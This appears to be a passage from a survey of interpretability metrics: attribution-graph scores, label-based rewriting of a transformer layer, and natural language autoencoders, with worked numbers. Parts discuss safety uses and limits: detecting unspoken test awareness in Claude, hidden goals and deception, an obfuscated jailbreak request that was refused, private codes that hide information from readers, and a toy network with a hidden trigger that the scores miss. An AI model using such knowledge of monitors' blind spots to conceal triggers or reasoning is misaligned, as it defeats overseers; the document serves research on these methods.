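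The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*. An ordinary transcoder reproduces the output of the MLP in one layer. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If a_j is the list of feature strengths at layer j, and W_j→i is the grid of weights that turns them into contributions to layer i, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer i is

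ŷ_i = W_1→i a_1 + W_2→i a_2 + … + W_i→i a_i

Building a graph then takes four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns. Hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.
2. Replace every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction of its output.
3. Add an *error node* for each layer and token. It contains the residual, in this case the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction.
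4. Calculate how much each node directly adds to each later one, which is the source's strength multiplied by a weight that is now fixed.

With the residuals added back, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because researchers have frozen every other nonlinear part of the model, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for building these graphs, can therefore compute the contributions exactly instead of estimating them.

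For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG". An error node has no incoming connections, so a path traced back to one stops there, and the researchers can't tell what influenced that node.

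Much of a model's output can depend on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues also ran an 18-layer research model without them, using a 10-million-feature transcoder and letting attention respond normally. To exclude easy cases, they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the prompts. On the other prompts, the error nodes in the attribution graph would have corrected the answer. The graph therefore needs a score for how much of the output depends on them.

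### Influence and the two graph scores

The scores are computed from a matrix A, which gives the share of each node's input that comes directly from each source node. To build A, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every direct contribution and divide it by the total for the receiving node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1.

Nodes also influence one another through longer paths. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength, and the grid A² contains the combined strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

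B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum ends after finitely many terms because the graph has no loops.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores that researchers calculate from these influences. The *completeness score* is the share of each node's input that comes from features or input tokens rather than error nodes, averaged over all nodes and weighted by each node's influence on the output. The *replacement score* is the share of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that start at an input token rather than an error node. It equals the total influence of the input tokens on the output.

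A graph with four nodes is enough to calculate both. An input token and an error node each contribute directly to one feature and to the output, and the feature contributes to the output.

| Source | Share of the feature's input | Share of the output's input | Total influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65 |
| Error node | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.35 |
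| Feature | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The replacement score is 0.65. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and receives 0.80 of its input from nodes other than the error node. The feature has a weight of 0.60 and receives 0.75. The weighted average is

(1 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.75) ÷ (1 + 0.60) = 1.25 ÷ 1.60 ≈ 0.78

The completeness score is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit for the path from the error node through the feature to the output. It counts the error node's input to the feature as unexplained, but the feature's contribution to the output as explained. The replacement score counts the whole path as unexplained.

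The gap between completeness and the replacement score grows with the number of steps. If every node on a chain receives 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 after two steps and about 0.33 after five.

### Reported graph scores

Ameisen and colleagues built two example graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". One graph uses a cross-layer transcoder, and the other uses ordinary transcoders, one per layer. Each setup has 10 million features in total.

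| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are for a single prompt. Across 260 short pieces of ordinary text, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

The two dictionaries leave a similar share unexplained at each step, so most of the difference in their replacement scores may come from the length of the paths. In two example graphs for another prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. If each graph is treated as a simple chain, the completeness scores above give rough replacement scores of 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported 0.61 and 0.37.

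Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may differ from the paths the model uses. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer transcoder combines them into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately strengthening each other, which the cross-layer graph omits. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph is the less accurate description. Its replacement score would not reflect this inaccuracy, because every step in it passes through a feature.

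A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so researchers remove the nodes and connections with the least influence. Everything they remove counts as error in the pruned graph. For the acronym prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", whose completion is "SG", the scores fell as the graph shrank.

| Share of influence kept when removing nodes | Nodes | Completeness |
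|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

On this prompt, the 55-node graph is much easier to study than the 236-node graph, but it leaves 30% of the weighted input unexplained instead of 13%. The diagrams in the published case studies are smaller still, because the researchers select parts of the pruned graph and group similar features. Ameisen and colleagues did not score these final diagrams, which leave out "boring" but necessary features such as one for recognizing a math problem.

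### Whether the graph matches the model

Both scores describe the rebuilt model, which gives the same output as the original on one prompt but may compute it differently. To compare the two, Ameisen and colleagues disabled features in the original model and measured the effects. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that disabling the first had on the second's activity. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. A feature's total influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct contribution or its strength did.

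These results support using the graphs to find which features probably matter. The test is less demanding for direct connections because the researchers kept the original attention patterns fixed here too, so changing one feature will almost necessarily change the next as the graph predicts. Indirect effects are more informative because a change to one feature has to pass through a second to reach a third.

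The two models agree less as a change passes through more layers. When the researchers made the same small change in both models and compared the results one layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared difference was about 0.4 of the size of the response. Over more layers the errors compounded, and the sizes of the two responses diverged much more than their directions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen rescaling factors are partly responsible.

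Larger dictionaries did somewhat worse on this test and made more severe errors in magnitude, even though their completeness and replacement scores were higher. An increase in either score is therefore weak evidence that the graph is closer to the original mechanism.

Interventions in individual case studies also suggest gaps. Setting a feature's strength to zero often had little effect on the output, so the researchers had to reverse its sign, sometimes at several times the original strength. They suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism. For the prompt "36+59=", reversing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which supports their account of a separate pathway for the last digit. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 changed it to 91, which has no equally simple explanation.

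### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes represent only what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. Anything the method holds fixed or excludes has no error node, so it doesn't lower either score.

The graphs' largest omission is what determines which tokens the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" leads back to the letter "B" in the prompt. It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that knowledge affected which token the model attended to. The researchers searched manually and found three crucial "correct answer" features, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism. A graph like this could have a completeness score near 1 and still miss the main part of the computation.

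Newer tools are meant to fill this gap. One on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models, adds attention features to the graph and traces what determines where the model attends.

Graphs of active features also leave out the inactive features that help explain a behavior. In Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. Haiku answers questions about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, they would have to decide which of tens of millions of inactive features might have mattered.

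Some prompts have so many error nodes that the graph is of little use. In one example, a user asked Haiku to write a macro for stealing passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and irregular capital letters, and Haiku refused. The graph shows features related to refusal at the start of the model's turn, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't tell how Haiku had recognized the request as harmful. They note that the transcoder probably reconstructs such text poorly because most of its training data looked different.

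This failure matters for safety because people trying to get around a model's safeguards are among the most likely to send strange inputs. An average score over ordinary text covers few such prompts, or none. A reader who wants to know how a model handled a suspicious request therefore needs the score for that request's graph, which would at least reveal the problem.

Taking absolute values can also understate how much an output depends on error nodes. Suppose an output receives +5 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node. Its net input is 2, and removing the error node would halve it. But the error node contributes only 1/10 of the total absolute input, so this part of the computation counts as 90% explained. Absolute values do keep the opposing features visible, whereas calculating net effects could make both seem unimportant.

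*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of cancellation. The method assigns every path through a network a positive or negative contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the output and the output for a baseline input. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, one neuron was strongly active on images of a 3 but barely affected the score for "3", because large positive and negative contributions along its 16,384 paths to the output canceled. The method can also find the strongest paths in a network with about 10²⁸ paths without listing the rest. But Liu and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, not on language models, and because the paths are unlabeled, their contributions don't explain what any path represents.

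### Newer graphs and what their scores cover

Open-source tools have made the graph scores easier to reproduce on public models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders. Transcoders trained with it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reached a completeness score of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8, and explained 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. The 10-million-feature transcoder from 2025 had a smaller reconstruction error, about 11.5%, but its example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Across models, then, a transcoder with more accurate reconstruction can have lower graph scores. Because the models and prompts differ, the higher scores don't show that the newer transcoders explain more.

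The scores also depend on the length of the input. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* uses features that describe whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. On 300 conversations of two, four or six turns, both scores rose with the number of turns. Longer conversations may spread the computation over more features, or the input tokens may account for a smaller share of the total influence. Nobody has tested these explanations, so a higher score on a longer conversation may be a poor measure of how well researchers understand the model's reply.

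Researchers also have to decide which features to trace. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, because the rest probably matter little and large graphs are hard to fit in memory. Two scores are comparable only if both count the omitted features as error or both ignore them.

Some graphs have no error nodes by design. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained further for reasoning, and uses features only for the difference between the two. The base model's own computation connects these features but has no labels. The researchers avoid error nodes by taking the response from the base model plus the learned features, not from the real reasoning model. The completeness formula would give such a graph a score of 1, although most of the computation would remain unexplained.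 This design is reasonable for studying what further training changed, but it would be poor for finding a goal that the base model already had.

Another way to avoid error nodes is to use the model's own neurons. Arora and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They measured the neurons inside each MLP before the layer mixes their outputs, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. On this task, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

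Neurons are parts of the original model, so they leave no reconstruction error. The result contradicts the common assumption that small circuits require dictionaries, at least for a simple grammatical task with template sentences. But the scores measure only whether the right neurons are in the circuit. Researchers still have to describe what each neuron does, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can contribute to a nearly perfect score without an accurate label.

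## How much survives when only the written labels are kept

Loss recovered doesn't depend on what the features are called. Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter test that does depend on the written labels, because it replaces the actual feature strengths with ones predicted from them. When researchers tried this on one layer of a small language model, the labels recovered almost none of the loss. A newer method describes each activation in free text, and a second model can reconstruct most of the activation's variance from that text. However, many statements in these texts are false, and critics doubt that the reconstruction score is evidence for the others.

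### How language models write and score labels

Language models usually write the labels. A label's score depends on how well a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the procedure to 2023, when Bills and others at OpenAI automated it for individual neurons in GPT-2.

Bills and others warned that a label can score well by describing something that occurs alongside what the neuron responds to. For example, "legal terms" might predict a feature for Latin phrases quite well if most of the Latin in the sample comes from court rulings, but it would fail on the Latin in a biology textbook.

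Predictions can go wrong in two ways, so researchers measure two rates:

sensitivity = active cases correctly predicted as active ÷ all active cases

specificity = inactive cases correctly predicted as inactive ÷ all inactive cases

Detection scoring, a common test, uses equal numbers of passages with and without the feature. A label with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% gets 85% of the answers right. Its positive predictions are much less reliable on ordinary text, because most features are rarely active. If a feature is active on 100 out of 100,000 tokens, the label picks out 90 of them, but it also picks out 20% of the other 99,900, or 19,980. Only about 0.4% of its positive predictions are right.

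A good label score is also weak evidence that the network has learned anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports similar automatic label scores for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. Some features may therefore be easy to label because they reflect patterns in the text itself, which remain even in an untrained network.

### Running a layer on its labels

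Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, carried out the stricter test on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to reproduce the output of the MLP in the sixth layer, using 32 active features per token. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each feature. The researchers then replaced the transcoder's encoder with predictions from the labels:

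1. Llama 3 8B, another language model, reads a feature's label and a passage. It rates from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
2. The prediction is the average rating, weighted by the probability that Llama gives to each number. With 70% on 0, 20% on 5 and 10% on 10, the prediction is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.
3. A rescaling step called quantile normalization gives each feature's predictions the same distribution as its real strengths. For a feature that is active on one token in 1,000, it sets all but the highest 0.1% of predictions to zero.
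4. The decoder turns the 32 largest predictions into a reconstruction, which the researchers splice in.

Testing 10,000 passages took about 327 million predictions. Paulo and Belrose expressed the damage by comparing the resulting loss with that of earlier checkpoints, which are copies of Pythia saved partway through its training.

| What replaces the MLP's output | Checkpoint with a similar loss |
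|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real feature strengths | Trained on 25% of the data |
| Transcoder with all strengths predicted from labels | Trained on 10–15% of the data |
| Zeros | About the same as with predicted strengths |
| Transcoder with predicted strengths, without rescaling | Barely trained |

The labels recovered close to 0% of the loss relative to a baseline of zeros. Always predicting "inactive", whatever the label, would have worked almost as well. The researchers got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer, although there, even with the real strengths, performance had already fallen to that of a checkpoint trained on about 10% of the data.

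The main cause was low specificity. Only 32 of the 32,768 features should be active on each token, so a predictor with 99% specificity would wrongly activate about 327 features, ten times as many as should be active. It would need a specificity of about 99.9% just to keep the wrong features from outnumbering the right ones. Paulo and Belrose measured an average specificity of only about 80%, or roughly 6,500 wrong features per token. Rescaling removes most of the false positives, but it also sets many correct predictions to zero, which lowers sensitivity.

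Labels with better detection scores had higher sensitivity and specificity. Replacing only part of the encoder did less damage when the researchers chose the features with the best-scoring labels than when they chose features at random. Replacing randomly chosen features did more damage than setting part of the transcoder to zero.

The experiment shows that these labels lacked detail, but it does not show how well better labels would work. Each label was a single sentence, and some errors may have come from Llama, a fairly small model, rather than from the labels. The rescaling was imprecise because it relied on a small sample of predictions. When Paulo and Belrose matched the real distribution more exactly, the rewritten model did better than with zeros. They expected a larger sample to have the same effect but lacked the resources to test this. In other respects the test was lenient, because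 the rescaling used information about each feature's real activity and the transcoder included a direct linear connection from input to output that has no labels.

### Turning activations into text and back

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

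The first model, the *verbalizer*, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token, and generates a description of the activation in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* is another copy that ends at the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description and outputs a new activation.

Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write down what a model would probably be "thinking about" when predicting the next token. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this warm start, the pair explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The two models then trained together by repeating three steps:

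1. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation h.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into a reconstruction ĥ, and the description earns a reward of −|h − ĥ|².
3. Training makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely and adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.

In the versions released for open models, h and ĥ both have length 1, so the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. A description that leads to a similarity of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.2, and one that leads to 0.8 gets −0.4. The reward doesn't depend on whether the description is true, or even readable. To keep the text in ordinary English, the researchers added a penalty for moving away from the wording learned in the warm start.

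After training, the pairs for the three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. This range is similar to the figures for dictionaries, but the task is different because a dictionary also has to reproduce each activation's length, which is the same for every activation here.

### How Anthropic's researchers tested the text

A high score could come from a hidden code, with the wording carrying information that a human reader would miss. If so, rewording the descriptions should destroy that information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their paragraphs and translated them into French. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. But in early experiments without a warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even as the variance explained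 rose.

To check the accuracy of the descriptions, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare individual claims with the passage that Opus 4.6 was reading. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that 64% of claims about the theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

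Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to verify individual claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

These tests can check claims about the passage, but not claims about the model's processing, such as that it is planning a rhyme. The researchers tested some of those by editing the description. Given a line that ends "had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to finish the couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the words connected with rabbits in the description with words connected with mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. In about half of the attempts, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

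In a more direct version of the test, the researchers replaced the activation itself with the reconstruction from the edited text, but this did not change Opus 4.6's behavior. In Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently led to "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyming plan. Therefore, even when a description mentions a plan and explains most of the variance, its reconstruction may not be enough to change what the model does.

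### Identifying an activation without describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it correctly explains the activation's role. Suppose a description links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those words alone. If the explanation were replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction. A false explanation that barely changed the reconstruction would therefore score about as well as a true one.

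They contrast this with an experiment on Haiku 3.5 in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that features for Texas led to the answer "Austin". When researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intervention could have shown that the explanation was wrong if it had been.

Šekrst and Geld also interpret the deletion results differently. False claims mattered more to the reconstruction when they were related to the passage, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close the wording is to the right topic. True claims would then matter most simply because they are usually the closest.

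The editing experiments may not answer the objection. In another test, the prompt contained a hidden rule that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering the model with the difference between the two versions, made odd answers more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the answer, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward a particular answer, would respond in the same way. The evidence also comes from steering, not from the reconstruction score.

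The same disagreement applies to the method's main safety application, detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions mentioned an evaluation more often in test transcripts than in real use, and generally less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. In seven of 16 evaluations, the descriptions flagged more than 5% of transcripts even though Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format could show the same pattern without the model believing it is being tested.

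Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, says the method "does speak for itself". The technical paper is more cautious and recommends reading descriptions for recurring themes, treating those themes as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. For example, descriptions suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

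Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that using a verbalizer has some advantages over questioning the model directly. The verbalizer receives a single activation rather than the whole conversation, so it has less material for drawing its own conclusions. Because training rewards it for encoding the activation fully, its output may be honest even when the model's own answers would not be. Šekrst and Geld answer that a text can encode an activation fully without explaining the activation's role.

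Šekrst and Geld acknowledge the researchers' safeguards but note that independent confirmation is hardest to get for hidden goals and deception, where it matters most. They propose that researchers test a sample of the claims about processing by intervening on the model, and report these claims separately from the text that only identifies the activation. They also propose requiring stronger evidence when acting on a false explanation would have serious consequences, and assuming that claims that can't be checked are wrong at least as often as those that can.

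This objection shows that a high reconstruction score is not evidence that the descriptions are right about what activations do. They could still be right, but the evidence for any particular description has to come from the other tests.

### High scores with mostly false text

Zhang and Turner tested how true the explanations must be to score well by training two natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. One had the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, they told Claude to write only false statements about each passage. The first autoencoder explained 70% of the variance and the second explained 68%, but a judge found 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible and 0.7% of the second one's. The first one's share of plausible claims had been 21% after the warm start, before training for reconstruction lowered it.

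Their results are also somewhat reassuring. When the warm-start summaries all ended with a call to destroy Carthage, training removed the sentence completely within 100 iterations. That sentence took up space in the description without helping the reconstructor.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tracked natural language autoencoders for three open models during training. As the variance explained rose, so did a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects in the descriptions, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.96. But the descriptions also became more useful to another model for answering specific questions about the passage.

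| Natural language autoencoder | Variance explained | Claims judged true or plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 24–64%, depending on the type of claim |
| Zhang and Turner, Qwen2.5-7B, usual warm start | 70% | 7.6% |
| Zhang and Turner, Qwen2.5-7B, false warm start | 68% | 0.7% |
| Lek and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | About 75% | 16.3% |
| Lek and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B | About 75% | 22.2% |

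The three works used different judges and instructions, so the values in the last column are only roughly comparable. Still, the row with the lowest variance explained has the most accurate claims.

Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons why false text can still allow good reconstruction. The descriptions usually quote the last token correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction. A version trained to write only the paragraph about the last token explained 67% of the variance. Alternatively, the false claims may vary with the passage in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to use. The text would then carry information that people can't read from it, as with leakage in a classifier's concept scores.

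Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations to test whether the reconstruction depended on it. Only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction, though the true share may be higher because the test often misses claims that matter. Paraphrasing did little harm, but hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend on the general topic. In small artificial settings, Dingeto did find private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor relied on but that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of.

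### Whether a reader can tell true from false

No reconstruction score can rule out a private code, as Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "buyer" and "seller" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and σ the swap, then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

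The reconstructions and the score stay the same, but a person who reads the descriptions literally will mistake every buyer for a seller. The argument works for any consistent, reversible change of wording. It doesn't show that training produces such changes, so Denamganaï also tested whether readers could use real descriptions to tell true statements from false ones.

For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote short true accounts and, for each, up to eight false versions with one or two altered claims. Another model then read the description of an activation from the conversation and chose the account that fitted it best. The result is the average share of false versions that rank below the true one. Some true accounts are easy to spot without any description, so the baseline uses a description from a different conversation:

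gain = (result − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.615 against a baseline of 0.56, a gain of 0.055 out of a possible 0.44, or about 12%. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was about 25%. The same reader gained 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account belonged to, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

Denamganaï found little sign that private codes were responsible for the low gains. A reconstructor trained for a different model could use Qwen's descriptions as well as Qwen's own reconstructor could. There was some evidence that Gemma's descriptions used a private code, but it did not explain the low gains.

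These accounts concerned the content of conversations, which anyone can check without a description. Another experiment was about the model's processing, specifically whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect the hint's influence. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers learned little about its influence from them. For this question, at least, the activations contained information that the descriptions left out.

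### Evidence that the text reflects the activation

A more basic objection is that the verbalizer may only rewrite the text near the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this usual objection, called text inversion, and gives evidence against it from models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. Descriptions of these models' activations stated the word at 14% to 27% of tokens. Copying can't explain this, but a verbalizer that recovered the hints might have guessed the word.

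Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave verbalizers artificial activations that don't correspond to any passage. They made these from word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" by combining the activations for three of the words, as in king − man + woman. Across four open models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the fourth word ("queen" in this example) when the activations came from the words' own tokens. The descriptions almost never named the subtracted word ("man").

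The description of an added word might already mention the answer, as the description of "woman" might mention "queen" in the example. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues kept only the analogies in which this never happened, 77% to 82% of descriptions still named the right word, so the added words alone did not explain the result. The text therefore follows the direction of the activation quite closely, at least for single words. This supports the claim that descriptions identify activations, which Šekrst and Geld don't dispute.

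### Changing the reward and the tests

The original reward may be zero for a true and informative description. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's expected squared distance from the activation is 2, the same as with no description.

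Lek and colleagues address this by also giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, which it must clean up using the description. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" helps the reconstructor choose between them, so using it earns a reward. On three open models, this change preserved substantial gains in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

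*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes a short final stage of training on Qwen3-8B in which a judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalized those it could show to be false. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When the researchers used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge checks claims against the passage, so the method does not directly improve claims about the model's processing. Mossing also co-authored the original Anthropic paper.

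Their new tests come closer to the conditions that Šekrst and Geld propose. In one, Qwen3-8B answers multiple-choice questions, some with misleading hints. The researchers ask again without the hint to see whether it caused the wrong answer, then check whether a judge can tell this from the description alone. Other tests cover knowledge that the model has but doesn't report well, such as the native language of an essay's author. Qwen3-8B answered these questions more accurately from the descriptions than from the essay, under almost every phrasing of the question.

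All the scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training iterations. After that, the hint test score stopped improving. Scores for identifying a book's historical period and for naming the method behind an answer to a math problem declined, even though the reconstructions kept getting better. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some of the information is missing from the activations, and that some disappears from the text because it doesn't help the reconstructor. They recommend testing natural language autoencoders on a wide range of tasks, since variance explained can rise while information that an auditor needs is lost.

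## How the scores compare, and how each can be high for a wrong explanation

The scores described so far differ in what researchers replace, what they measure and what counts as a score of 0. Even a perfect score on any one of them leaves some question about the explanation unanswered.

| Score | Replacement | Measurement | Baseline (score of 0) | Tests labels? | A score of 1 doesn't show that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
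| Concept completeness | One layer's activation, rebuilt from concept scores | Accuracy on the true classes | Random guessing | No | the classifier uses the concepts or gives the same answers |
| Loss recovered | One layer's activation, rebuilt from active features | Loss on the next token | Zeros or the average activation | No | the model's predictions stay the same |
| Variance explained | None | Squared distance between activation and reconstruction | Average activation | No | the model computes with these features |
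| Circuit faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | Performance on one task | Every component replaced | No | the model has no backup circuit |
| Replacement score of an attribution graph | MLPs, by a transcoder plus its residual | Share of paths that start at an input token | All paths start at error nodes | No | the original model takes the same steps |
| Loss recovered from labels | Feature strengths, by predictions from the labels | Loss on the next token | Zeros | Yes | the labels describe the features' effects |
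| Variance explained by a natural language autoencoder | None | Squared distance between activation and reconstruction from text | Average activation | Only as clues for rebuilding | the text is true |

High values in several rows are less reassuring than they look, because different scores can miss the same thing.

### A small network with a trigger

Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions, and the right answer is "yes" when a fact A is true, which is half the time. The network gives the right answer with 99% confidence unless the input contains a trigger T, in which case it gives the wrong answer with 99% confidence. T appears in one input in 1,000, independently of A. The researchers' concept list contains only A.

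The network is right on 99.9% of inputs. A map that uses only A is right on all of them, so the concept-completeness score is

(1 − 0.5) ÷ (0.999 − 0.5) = 0.5 ÷ 0.499 ≈ 1.002

For loss recovered, the baseline gives even odds and has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.6931 nats. The network's own average loss is 0.999 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.001 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.0146. With a reconstruction that keeps A and drops T, the loss is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.0101. The score is

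1 − (0.0101 − 0.0146) ÷ (0.6931 − 0.0146) ≈ 100.7%

The third score is the share of influence that passes through named features. On a triggered input, the usual path from A still pushes toward the right answer, say with strength 1. The reversal must push the other way with strength 2 to leave a net effect of −1, so it supplies two thirds of the influence by absolute size. The named share is 1 on ordinary inputs and 0.33 on triggered ones, so the average is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.33 ≈ 0.9993.

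The first two scores are above 1 because the explanation gives the right answer more often than the network does. A correct explanation that included T would reproduce the network's mistakes and score exactly 1, so a researcher who picked the explanation with the higher score would leave the trigger out. In the method of Yeh and colleagues, adding T to the list would leave the score at 1.002, because they train the map to give right answers and it would learn not to use T. T's ConceptSHAP value would be 0, the same as for a concept that the network doesn't use.

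A score above 1 is a weak sign that something is missing, since small errors elsewhere in the reconstruction would bring it back below 1. Barez and colleagues suggest developing a bounded version of loss recovered, but simply capping scores at 1 would remove this sign.

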